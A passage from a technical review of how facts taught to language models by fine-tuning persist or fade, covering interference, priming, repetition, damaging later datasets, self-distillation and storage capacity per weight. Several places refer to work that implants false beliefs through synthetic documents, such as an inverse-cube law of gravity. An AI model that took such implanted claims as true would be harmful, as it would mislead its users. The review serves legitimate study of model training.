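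Keyword recall is also different from belief. A model can complete the sentence about Uranus from memory and still answer "Earth" when someone asks where mammals come from. Slocum and colleagues graded their implanted claims by how plausible the model would find them beforehand. The least plausible claims, such as a law of gravity based on the inverse cube of distance, held up less well. So implausibility, which seems to help a passage stay in memory, may also make it harder for the model to accept the passage as true.

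### Does the fact stay out of the way?

Sun and colleagues suggest that conflicting facts last because they hardly interfere with the task. They added up the weight changes from the fact and, separately, those from Alpaca, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two totals, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The result was 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two successive blocks of ten presentations of the fact.

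Learning Alpaca should neither undo the fact nor reinforce it, according to the interference condition applied to a whole stretch of training instead of a single step. If the total change from Alpaca is ten times as long as the change from the fact, a cosine of 0.003 means that learning Alpaca moves the weights only 3% as far along the fact's direction as learning the fact did, and it moves them forwards.

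The explanation is incomplete, though. Two random directions in a space of eight billion weights typically have a cosine of about 1/√8,000,000,000, or 0.00001, so almost any two unrelated pieces of training would be expected to have a cosine near zero. Sun and colleagues report the cosine only for conflicting facts, which means it can't explain why the other types faded faster. The explanation also doesn't account for the rapid early forgetting and, like the single-step formula, leaves out the curvature of the loss.

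O'Neill and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a penalty that pushed the LoRA update for each new fact away from the directions of earlier updates. The penalty reduced the average overlap between updates from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required the model to use earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to show a benefit. The overlap was tiny even without the penalty, and the model still got more than half of these questions wrong.

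The model's memory of the fact depended on a small share of the weights. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the fact survived when they undid the smallest 90% of the weight changes from learning it, but was lost when they undid the largest 20%. When they pruned the combined changes from Alpaca and the fact every 500 steps, keeping only the largest 15%, the model forgot the fact almost completely, while its performance on Alpaca barely changed. A developer who prunes updates to save space could therefore delete a taught fact without seeing any sign of it in the task scores.

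### Spill-over onto other questions

The model also used the conflicting facts in answers where they didn't belong. After learning that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, it gave "79" for their running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Sun and colleagues call this priming. Ordinary and scrambled passages caused much less priming.

In a follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), the same group studied priming on a larger scale. They expanded Outlandish to 1,320 passages, ranging from true facts to scrambled words, and tested PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. After a model learned that people associate joy with the colour vermilion, for example, it might also describe polluted water as vermilion. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword before training. Priming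 was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little when it was higher. Three presentations of a passage, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce this pattern.

The follow-up tested the models right after they learned each passage, so it didn't measure how long the different kinds of fact last. The claim that conflicting facts outlast ordinary ones still rests mainly on the original five.

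### How many presentations, and when

How many times a fact must be presented depends partly on what else the model is learning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite emails, some of which contained a four-digit code for the model to memorise. When some codes appeared more often than others, from two to 64 times, the model showed clear traces of those that appeared only twice and could reproduce many of those that appeared four times. When every code appeared just twice, the traces disappeared. The total number of codes also differed between these runs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but it does mean that a count that works in one dataset may fail in another.

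When a model sees a fact can matter more than how often it sees it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a few presentations near the end of training could leave a stronger memory than many more presentations earlier. The *Hubble* models showed the same pattern in pretraining: those that saw the test passages only early did worse on the final memory tests than those that saw them late. The models had less time to forget the late facts before the test, so these results don't mean that late facts are more durable.

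The evidence on spacing is mixed. Tirumala and colleagues found no advantage in spreading out the repetitions, and Sun and colleagues saw long-lasting memories whether the presentations came all at once or at regular intervals. Spacing may still make each repetition more useful. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, by Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), a small model had mostly lost its advantage on text it had seen one to five billion tokens earlier. Repeating text after a gap of four billion tokens then lowered the loss as fast as training on new text. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) brought old texts back sooner if the model predicted them poorly. With this schedule, TinyLlama scored 49% on questions about old Wikipedia articles, compared with 25% when it reviewed the same planned share of old text at random.

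### Repeating or rewording

Varied wording clearly helps a model use a fact, but its effect on retention is much less certain. O'Neill and colleagues compared training on one statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 different examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. Just after training on the repeated statement, models often stated the fact correctly without answering the question. Accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted such responses than when they didn't. With varied examples, the gap was three or four points.

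To see whether variety also makes a fact last, they taught a model one fact in either style, followed by ten others in either style. They repeated this for 24 original facts, with the following accuracy on the original fact at the end:

| Original fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Taught by repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

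The style of the later lessons made a difference of about 38 points, but the style of the original lesson made no clear difference. Repetition also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may be why it did more damage to earlier facts. Chang and colleagues likewise found only a small and inconsistent advantage for paraphrased passages. Together, these results give little reason to expect rewording alone to protect a fact.

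Skills may behave differently from facts. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained one copy of a nine-billion-weight Qwen model on 579 worked mathematics solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both copies solved about 95% of the test problems. After one pass through unrelated everyday instructions, the first copy fell to 86.0% while the second stayed at 94.8%. A third copy, which saw the same 579 problems as often as the first but with a new solution each time, scored 95.0%. Repeating the exact texts made the skill fragile, but the model could already solve such problems before this training. This is a reason to test heavily repeated facts after further training, although it doesn't show that they will fade faster.

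### Memorising one string after another

Memorising some material can also make a model forget later material more slowly. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained Pythia-1B on a series of random strings of 1,024 letters, with 50 passes over each before moving to the next. The model forgot old strings as it learned new ones, but it forgot those from later in the series more slowly. It also learned later strings faster. The first string took 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy, but after fifteen others, a new string took eight.

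Speicher and colleagues don't know why this happens. They used a falling learning rate in most of their experiments. If the rate fell over the whole series, that would also slow forgetting, but it would not explain the faster learning. If facts behave the same way, teaching a set of disposable facts first might help the model retain the important ones. This is a guess, because the later training in these experiments consisted only of more random strings. Memorising a random string on its own can also make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, though Speicher and colleagues could avoid this by mixing the strings with natural text.

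### Choosing a first stage

The first precaution is to keep the answer out of the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that when the input contained the code, the model learned to copy it and barely memorised it, even after many repetitions. The same could happen when a developer trains a model on customer questions with the product manual pasted above them. Removing the product names from the input forces the model to recall them, but it then gets less practice at using a manual.

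A developer can reasonably start by presenting a single fact about ten times in varied wording, which was enough for some recall to last in Sun and colleagues' experiment. More presentations are needed if the model can't recall the fact when asked in new wording or after a short trial of unrelated training. Generating and checking the variations takes work, but pairing 20 versions of one sentence with 20 of another gives up to 400 passages.

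A model can also learn to recall facts flexibly from less varied text, but it needs more repetition. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise 100 invented authorship facts in one fixed form, with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. They then trained it on 50 of the facts with a single natural prompt. After this short second phase, the model answered 98% of differently worded questions correctly if it had made ten passes over the facts while memorising them, but only 35% if it had made three. They did not test whether the facts survived later training.

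For a surprising fact, the developer can reduce spill-over by putting related words before the unexpected one, for example by describing a bright red-orange colour before naming it vermilion. In the follow-up, Sun and colleagues used such rewrites to reduce priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original passages. But the rewrites work by making the keyword less surprising. If surprise helps a fact last, they may also cause the model to forget it sooner, though Sun and colleagues did not measure this.

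If the developer controls the order of training, the most important facts should come late, so that fewer training steps follow them. But those facts may then disturb what the model learned earlier. A developer who also controls the later data can add occasional reminders. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one reminder in every 2,400 examples was enough for a single fact. At that rate, reminders for 1,000 facts would make up more than 40% of the training examples.

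## Which later training data do the damage

Later datasets that leave out a taught fact can still differ enormously in how much of it they erase. Chen and colleagues ran their two-stage test with nine kinds of later data. They first taught Llama-3-8B one of three sets of 2,000 items: questions about obscure people and works from PopQA, quiz questions from TriviaQA, or random codes, such as the key e6395973 with the value 8219acf2. The later datasets were the same size.

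Four of the later datasets also consisted of facts. Three were public collections (LAMA, EntityQuestions and WebQA), and the fourth was a new batch of the same kind as the first-stage set. The other five were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), EvolCode and APPS (programming), and UltraChat (conversation). Chen and colleagues repeated most of the experiment with Mistral-7B. The table gives retention, which here means the percentage of first-stage items that each model still answered correctly.

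| Later data | Llama, codes | Llama, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, codes | Mistral, PopQA | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as first stage | 0.5 | 49.8 | 45.6 | – | – | – |
| LAMA | 2.1 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| EntityQuestions | 17.4 | 57.8 | 40.5 | 15.4 | 92.3 | 86.4 |
| WebQA | 33.8 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 29.6 | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| *Average, new facts* | 13.5 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
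| GSM8K | 24.4 | 19.0 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 96.9 | 4.8 |
| MATH | 27.3 | 92.4 | 87.6 | 1.5 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| EvolCode | 49.5 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 12.7 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| APPS | 26.7 | 55.1 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 96.9 | 79.9 |
| UltraChat | 66.6 | 48.5 | 67.6 | 51.9 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| *Average, other data* | 38.9 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 16.8 | 96.8 | 75.3 |

On average, Llama forgot more after learning new facts than after training on chat, code and mathematics. It kept 39.8% of its TriviaQA answers after new facts and 57.9% after the other data. Two datasets lower these averages considerably. Llama kept only 4.3% of its TriviaQA answers after training on LAMA and 9.4% after GSM8K. Without those two datasets, the TriviaQA averages are 51.6% after new facts and 70.0% after the other data. For PopQA, they are 60.0% and 68.3%. Llama still forgot more after new facts, but for PopQA the difference is small compared with the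 variation within either group of datasets.

Chen and colleagues suggest that new facts cause more forgetting because similar tasks interfere with each other. This fits the random codes, which Llama forgot almost completely after learning more random codes. It fits the quiz questions less well. New TriviaQA questions are about as similar to the old ones as later data can be, yet after training on them, the model still answered ten times as many old questions correctly as it did after training on LAMA.

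The model also forgot the codes easily, whatever data it was trained on next. This may be partly because an answer counts as correct only if all eight characters are right. If the model had an independent 90% chance of remembering each character, it would reproduce only 43% of the codes. A developer who needs a model to remember serial numbers or long product names should therefore expect worse results than the PopQA figures.

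Mistral retained at least 96.7% of its PopQA answers after training on each of the five other datasets, and 66.9% even after LAMA. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral with a learning rate only a fifth as high as Llama's, so this doesn't show that Mistral is inherently better at retaining facts. In Mistral, the contrast between new facts and other data holds for PopQA, almost disappears for the codes and reverses for TriviaQA, where GSM8K alone pulls down the average for other data. But LAMA did more damage than EntityQuestions or WebQA in all six columns, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

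They also trained Llama on two later datasets in a row. After learning the codes, then WebQA, then EntityQuestions, it still gave 37.0% of the codes correctly. Surprisingly, that is more than it kept after WebQA alone (33.8%) or EntityQuestions alone (17.4%). Training on the second set of new facts may have brought some codes back, or the difference may be variation between runs. Because this result is unexplained, the experiment can't be used to estimate how damage adds up over several stages.

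### Two mathematics datasets with opposite effects

In Llama, training on GSM8K did far more damage than training on MATH, although both datasets consist of mathematics problems with worked solutions. 87.6% of the TriviaQA answers survived MATH, but only 9.4% survived GSM8K. For PopQA, the figures were 92.4% and 19.0%. In Mistral, GSM8K again wiped out the TriviaQA answers but had no effect on PopQA.

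The 9.4% figure is in doubt because Chen and colleagues published a second set of results for Llama without any protection against forgetting, as the baseline for their replay experiments. In that set, the model kept 57.6% of its TriviaQA answers after GSM8K, and 33.6% of its PopQA answers instead of 19.0%. The second set is higher in all 24 combinations that appear in both, but the other 22 gaps are at most 8.2 points. GSM8K is nearly as destructive as LAMA in the first set, but in the second it does about as much damage to TriviaQA as EvolCode. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

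The collapse is probably real, since it also happened in Mistral, but its size may depend on chance differences between runs. One possible cause is that the model changed the form of its answers. A model that has just memorised 2,000 worked solutions might respond to a quiz question with a calculation, which exact-match scoring would count as forgetting. Another is the effect that *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes, in which new answers from one narrow part of the vocabulary shift all the old answers in the same direction. GSM8K's answers are all numbers, but so are many of MATH's, so neither explanation accounts for the difference between the two datasets. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would help identify the cause, and a developer who sees a sudden collapse should do that before concluding that the facts are gone.

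### A second stage pushed to the extreme

Chen and colleagues deliberately made the models overfit the later data to cause as much forgetting as possible, so these percentages aren't a forecast for a typical training run. The models memorised the examples instead of learning a general skill. After learning TriviaQA and then GSM8K, Llama could solve 98.8% of the GSM8K problems it had trained on but 27.2% of new ones. For MATH, the figures were 98.3% and 8.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that chat, code and mathematics would do much less harm without this overfitting.

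This treatment seems to have damaged the models more broadly. Without any mixing, their scores on the four-option MMLU exam questions fell to between 17.5% and 19.0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, probably because the models had stopped answering in the expected form. In the runs that began with random codes, Llama learned only 5.4% of the APPS problems in the second stage but forgot almost three quarters of its codes. A model can therefore forget taught facts even when it learns little of the new task.

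Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on varied requests and good responses, does much less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports forgetting of about 9 to 15 points on language benchmarks and 4 to 9 points on mathematics benchmarks, where the gains were larger than the losses. These benchmarks test abilities from pretraining, however, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model retains a small set of newly taught facts.

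In an appendix, Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the contrast between facts and other data. The datasets differ in many ways that they did not control for, and some don't fit the overall pattern: GSM8K caused a lot of forgetting, and WebQA caused little. One of these differences may be the amount of training. For most of the fact sets, training continued until the loss fell below 0.0001, while the random codes got a fixed 20 passes. A dataset may therefore do more damage because the model trains on it for longer.

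In the same paper, Chen and colleagues found that training on a dataset can leave most taught facts intact and still damage facts from pretraining. They selected PopQA questions that Llama could already answer and trained the model directly on the later datasets. After MATH, it could still answer 18.3% of them, compared with 92.4% for taught PopQA facts. It could answer 7.4% after APPS and 27.3% after LAMA. The first stage may have protected the taught facts by training the model to give short answers to these prompts. The batch sizes also differed, at 128 examples per step for the pretrained facts and 32 for the taught ones. Either way, a ranking of later datasets by how much they damage pretrained facts may not hold for fine-tuned facts, and most research into why new facts are harmful has used pretrained facts.

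### Why new facts displace old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, pretrained a model on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people and tracked its recall of the original ones. Recall collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, though some accuracy remained. The collapse was worse when there were more new people, but the model did eventually start to learn the new biographies. The model had only 44 million weights, and the facts it lost came from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

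Stopping the later training early may preserve very few of the old facts, because they can disappear before the model has learned the new ones.

Zucchet and colleagues link the collapse to misplaced confidence. Once a model has learned facts about particular people, it also gives confident answers about people not in its training data, and these are almost always wrong. Training on new people then has to undo this confidence before it can teach the correct answers, and the weight changes corrupt what the model had already learned. Fine-tuning on people from the pretraining data had no such effect. In a variant with 128,000 people, where the model had learned roughly half the facts about the less frequent ones, further training on them raised its accuracy to nearly 70% without a sudden drop elsewhere.

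The researchers also looked for where in the model the damage occurs. A language model has attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which appear to hold most of the associations between a name and its attributes. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention layers, trained to match random keys with values, forgot in much the same way. This suggests that training on the new people overwrites or distorts associations in the feed-forward layers.

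*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in full-sized pretrained models. Earlier research had found that models give more false answers after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues treat these errors as forgetting, and count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

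The researchers took questions about four relations, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book, and asked the model each one 20 times with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts they had kept out of training. They also trained a second copy on known facts alone.

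Accuracy on the held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. The copy that trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%. In two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, accuracy on the held-out facts ended 11 to 12 points lower when the training included unknown facts. The damage therefore came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

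Facts that the model knew less well were more vulnerable. On facts the smaller model had gotten right only some of the time beforehand, accuracy fell by about 21 points. On facts it hardly ever got right, even training on known facts lowered accuracy from around 16% to below 5%. If fine-tuned facts behave similarly, later data could erase a fact the model has already partly forgotten, even if the same data would leave a recently learned fact intact.

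### Similar names, more forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues next tested whether the damage depends on the number of new facts or on their resemblance to the old ones. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it was trained on a million new facts, its accuracy on the held-out facts had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the random identifiers.

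With 10,000 new facts, they also tried two kinds of partly scrambled name. The cosine similarity here compares the model's internal representation of each invented name with those of real cities, before fine-tuning:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces scrambled | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece scrambled | 0.64 | 7.2 |
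| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The type of answer made almost no difference. With a million new facts using realistic place names, the drop was 38 to 41 points whether the country given as the answer was real, invented or a random label.

A simplified model of memory explains this pattern. Suppose the weights link a representation of each subject, called its key, to its answer. A training step on a new fact then changes the score of every possible answer for every old subject:

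change in an answer's score for the old subject ≈ η × (how much the step favours that answer) × (overlap between the two keys)

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly. The model forgets where Milan is once Greece scores higher than Italy. This is more likely when the new facts together cause a larger disturbance, and less likely when Italy leads the next-highest-scoring country by a wider margin. The disturbance is proportional to η√*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps, so a hundred times as many new facts with the same average overlap would cause ten times the disturbance.

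Kaplan and colleagues offer this as a qualitative account, and it does not correctly predict the size of the losses. Given the similarities in the table, a million random identifiers should disturb old facts about six times as much as 10,000 realistic names, but the identifiers caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The cosine similarity probably includes features that all names share and that don't disturb old facts.

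Intrusions of this kind also occur among fine-tuned facts. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts taught by repetition for which their model failed every question at the end of training. In 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. The overlap account doesn't fully explain the results from Chen and colleagues, because training on LAMA erased nearly all of the random codes, which look nothing like the people and places in LAMA.

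### Learning new facts with less damage

Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a remedy. They first train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. They then train the model on all the facts, with an added penalty when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in normal training.

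Methods that restrict changes to the weights worked less well. The best of them, LoRA, left held-out accuracy at 83.4%, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation. If the later data don't need to teach any facts, another option is to train only the attention layers. This kept held-out accuracy at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1% of the unknown facts. (One passage in the appendix says that training all the attention layers doesn't protect old facts, which contradicts the figures in the same paper, so this option needs a trial before anyone relies on it.)

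Both methods also worked on more realistic data. When the smaller model trained on 15,000 Alpaca instructions, its accuracy on known facts dropped 7.4 points from its peak, to 2.6 points below where it had started. The drop from the peak was only 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference between the two methods amounts to about two answers.

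All these measurements concern pretrained facts. To protect a fine-tuned fact, a developer would presumably make the frozen copy after the first stage, once the model has learned the fact, but Kaplan and colleagues did not try this. The method also requires control over the later training, which a developer who hands the model to customers doesn't have.

### Ranking a planned dataset by risk

It is reasonable to treat an untested dataset as high risk if it teaches many new facts, particularly about subjects whose names resemble those in the facts the model was fine-tuned on earlier. Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues showed that new facts are riskier when taught by repeating one statement than when taught with varied examples. A narrow dataset is also a risk if the model will train on it until it has memorised it. Varied instructions that the model sees only a few times are safer, and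 material it already knows is probably safest.

At a finer level, similarity barely predicts which tasks damage which documents. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from pretraining. They then compared these increases with several measures of similarity between each task and each document, based on their words, internal representations and gradients. No correlation reached 0.1. This is compatible with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, who varied only the names, because real datasets differ in many other ways at once, which can easily hide the effect of similar names.

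Past damage was a better predictor. Jin and Ren recorded the damage in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each document. They could explain more than half of the variation by multiplying one number for how harmful each task is by one number for how fragile each document is. To predict the effect of a new task, they fine-tuned a model on it, measured the damage to 30 old examples and used the grid to estimate the rest. Their predictions of which answers an instruction-tuned model would lose scored 58 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 6 for random guessing. Adding a number for the task to a number for the example scored almost as well, at 56.

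A developer with a few thousand taught facts doesn't need the grid, because testing the facts directly takes little compute. The developer can run a trial on each candidate dataset, starting from the same checkpoint and using the learning rate and batch size planned for the real run, and test the taught facts several times in the first few hundred steps. This should catch a collapse like the one Zucchet and colleagues saw. It can miss damage that builds up over many passes through the data, so if the real run will repeat its data 20 times, at least one trial should do the same.

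Testing more facts makes it easier to distinguish datasets that do similar amounts of damage. If the model retains about half the answers, a random sample of 30 facts gives a standard error of 9 percentage points. A sample that size can separate LAMA from MATH in Llama's TriviaQA results, but not EvolCode from UltraChat. With 400 facts, the standard error is 2.5 points. These figures account only for which facts were sampled, not for variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues reported both 9.4% and 57.6% for what should have been the same experiment, so a second run with a different random seed is worthwhile before deciding whether a dataset does damage.

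## Model size and spare capacity

Larger models have more weights in which to store facts, but the evidence is mixed on whether they keep facts longer. When researchers start models of different sizes from the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forget less, but a widely cited study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights found that the larger ones forgot more. Most of these experiments measure general ability or pretrained knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about facts taught by fine-tuning.

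### Forgetting at equal pretraining loss

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English web text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. They stopped when a model reached a fixed loss on Spanish and measured how much its loss on English had risen. Among models with six million weights, those with longer pretraining forgot more. When models of different sizes had reached the same English loss before fine-tuning, the larger ones forgot less.

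Their explanation is that a model can store Spanish alongside English while it has spare capacity, but has to overwrite some of its English once it is full. They tested this by adding a penalty for changing the model's earlier predictions. With the penalty, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but a six-million-weight model pretrained on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, could not. A stronger penalty preserved more of the second model's English but made it learn less Spanish.

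Many models in use were trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight, so it might also have little spare capacity. However, most of the models Marek and colleagues tested had 46 million weights or fewer, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from size and loss without measuring what the models had stored. Long pretraining might also increase forgetting in another way, such as by making a model's predictions more sensitive to small weight changes.

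Comparing models at equal pretraining loss is also unusual. A larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger models in this experiment had trained on fewer tokens. Released models that differ in size have often trained on similar amounts of text, in which case the larger one has a lower loss as well as more weights. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) increased the pretraining text roughly in proportion to model size, and they too found less forgetting in larger models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights.

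### Two to four bits per weight

Whether a model is full depends on how much each weight can store. Researchers measure this in bits. One bit can record a choice between two equally likely options, so recording which of 200 equally likely birthplaces is correct takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers at random, so a model could not work out one from another. Each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information excluding the name, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), with 16 bits for the birth date and 8 for the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the smallest number of bits a model must store to predict the biographies as well as it did. Across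 many model sizes, this number peaked at about two bits per weight when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit per weight when it saw each fact 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the sequences with the model's predictions than without them, and counted this saving as information stored in the model. As they increased the amount of data, the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two studies into a range of two to four bits per weight.

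These are capacities under favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Compressing a trained model to four bits per weight also reduced its capacity, to 0.7 bits of information per weight.

### How larger models can appear to forget more

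Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. (This is a different group from the Luo and colleagues who used an artificial grammar.) They trained four sizes of the BLOOMZ model on five tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on MMLU exam questions, reasoning and reading comprehension. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from the starting score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, the average drop rose from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

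The larger models had more to lose. Guessing gives 25% on both MMLU and the reading test. The smallest model started at 27.2% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues themselves suggest that the higher starting scores of the larger models may explain the trend. The table adds a new calculation from their published scores, the share of the above-chance score that each model had lost by the end:

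| Weights | MMLU, start to end | Reported forgetting | Above-chance score lost | Reading, start to end | Reported forgetting | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 to 23.8 | 9.5% | all | 36.8 to 27.3 | 18.0% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 to 24.5 | 10.7% | all | 42.7 to 30.1 | 24.3% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 to 24.3 | 14.6% | all | 48.3 to 31.4 | 27.6% | 73% |
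| 7.1 billion | 33.1 to 25.6 | 18.4% | 92% | 48.8 to 33.1 | 26.8% | 66% |

By this measure, the largest model forgot least on both tests. The MMLU difference is too small to mean much because all four models finished close to chance. The reading result is more convincing, although the largest model lost more points than the smallest (15.7 against 9.5).

Differences in starting accuracy are less of a problem for taught facts, because the first stage of training can bring models of every size close to 100%. Models with similar accuracy may still assign different probabilities to the facts, so it makes sense to compare log probabilities as well.

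A larger model may also learn more from the same later training, and forget more as a result. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA matrices of six different sizes. He measured forgetting by how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-word choices on Wikipedia text. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell. When the loss on news articles dropped by 0.1, the forgetting measure rose by about 0.11, largely regardless of how many weights he trained. Kalajdzievski infers that larger models forget more mainly because they fit the new data better, but he tested only one underlying model.

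A better fit to the new data probably explains only part of the BLOOMZ result. After training on writing explanations, the largest model scored 68.7 on that task and the three-billion-weight model scored 67.1. Both scored 59.7 at writing questions. The largest model therefore doesn't seem to have learned much more, though these scores are only a rough substitute for the loss. Marek and colleagues trained every model to the same loss on the new data and found less forgetting in larger models.

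Average accuracy can also hide changes in what a model knows. In one of Kalajdzievski's tests, accuracy on difficult science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, yet the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of questions. Some answers had become correct and others wrong. Comparing model sizes by average accuracy could therefore miss most of this forgetting.

### Evidence from models above 30 billion weights

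*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* deals with both measurement problems by following each question separately and correcting for lucky guesses. It covers models of up to 32 billion weights and generally finds slightly less forgetting in larger ones. For example, Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all forgot little after training on small sets of worked reasoning, and the larger ones forgot marginally less. After training on large reasoning datasets, neither size nor any other single factor explained the results. The paper also mentions a report from DeepSeek that instruction tuning made a 67-billion-weight model worse at completing sentences, so forgetting can still occur at that size.

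Other recent work finds little benefit from size. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models and found no consistent trend with size for most abilities, although small models lost more of their ability to cite sources. In *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models started with better general abilities but still lost a substantial part of them when trained to high accuracy on science questions. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model under some training settings and little or none under others, and concludes that limited capacity alone doesn't explain forgetting.

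### Do a few thousand facts fill a model?

The following estimate is original and doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose a developer teaches 5,000 facts to a model with seven billion weights, and each fact takes 100 bits. That is a generous allowance, because choosing one of 160 million names takes about 27 bits and choosing one of a million birthplaces takes about 20. At two bits per weight:

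- The facts need 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 bits.
- The model can hold 7 billion × 2 = 14 billion bits.
- The facts take up about 0.004% of the capacity, or one part in 28,000.

If 99.9% of the model's capacity were already in use, the remaining 14 million bits would still be 28 times what the facts need. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a 20-fold reduction in capacity when the training data included useless text. At that reduced capacity of 0.05 bits per weight, the model could still hold 350 million bits, or 700 times what the facts need.

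LoRA leaves less spare capacity because only the added matrices can change. A typical setup for Llama 2 7B, with matrices of rank 16 throughout the model, adds about 40 million weights. If we assume these also store two bits each, they can hold 80 million bits, which is 160 times what the facts need.

A model needs far more capacity to memorise the documents that teach an implanted belief than to store the belief itself. The standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues uses 40,000 synthetic documents. If each has 500 words and each word carries 10 bits, memorising all of them word for word would take 200 million bits. This is 1.4% of the capacity of a seven-billion-weight model and 0.14% of the capacity of the 70-billion-weight model they used.

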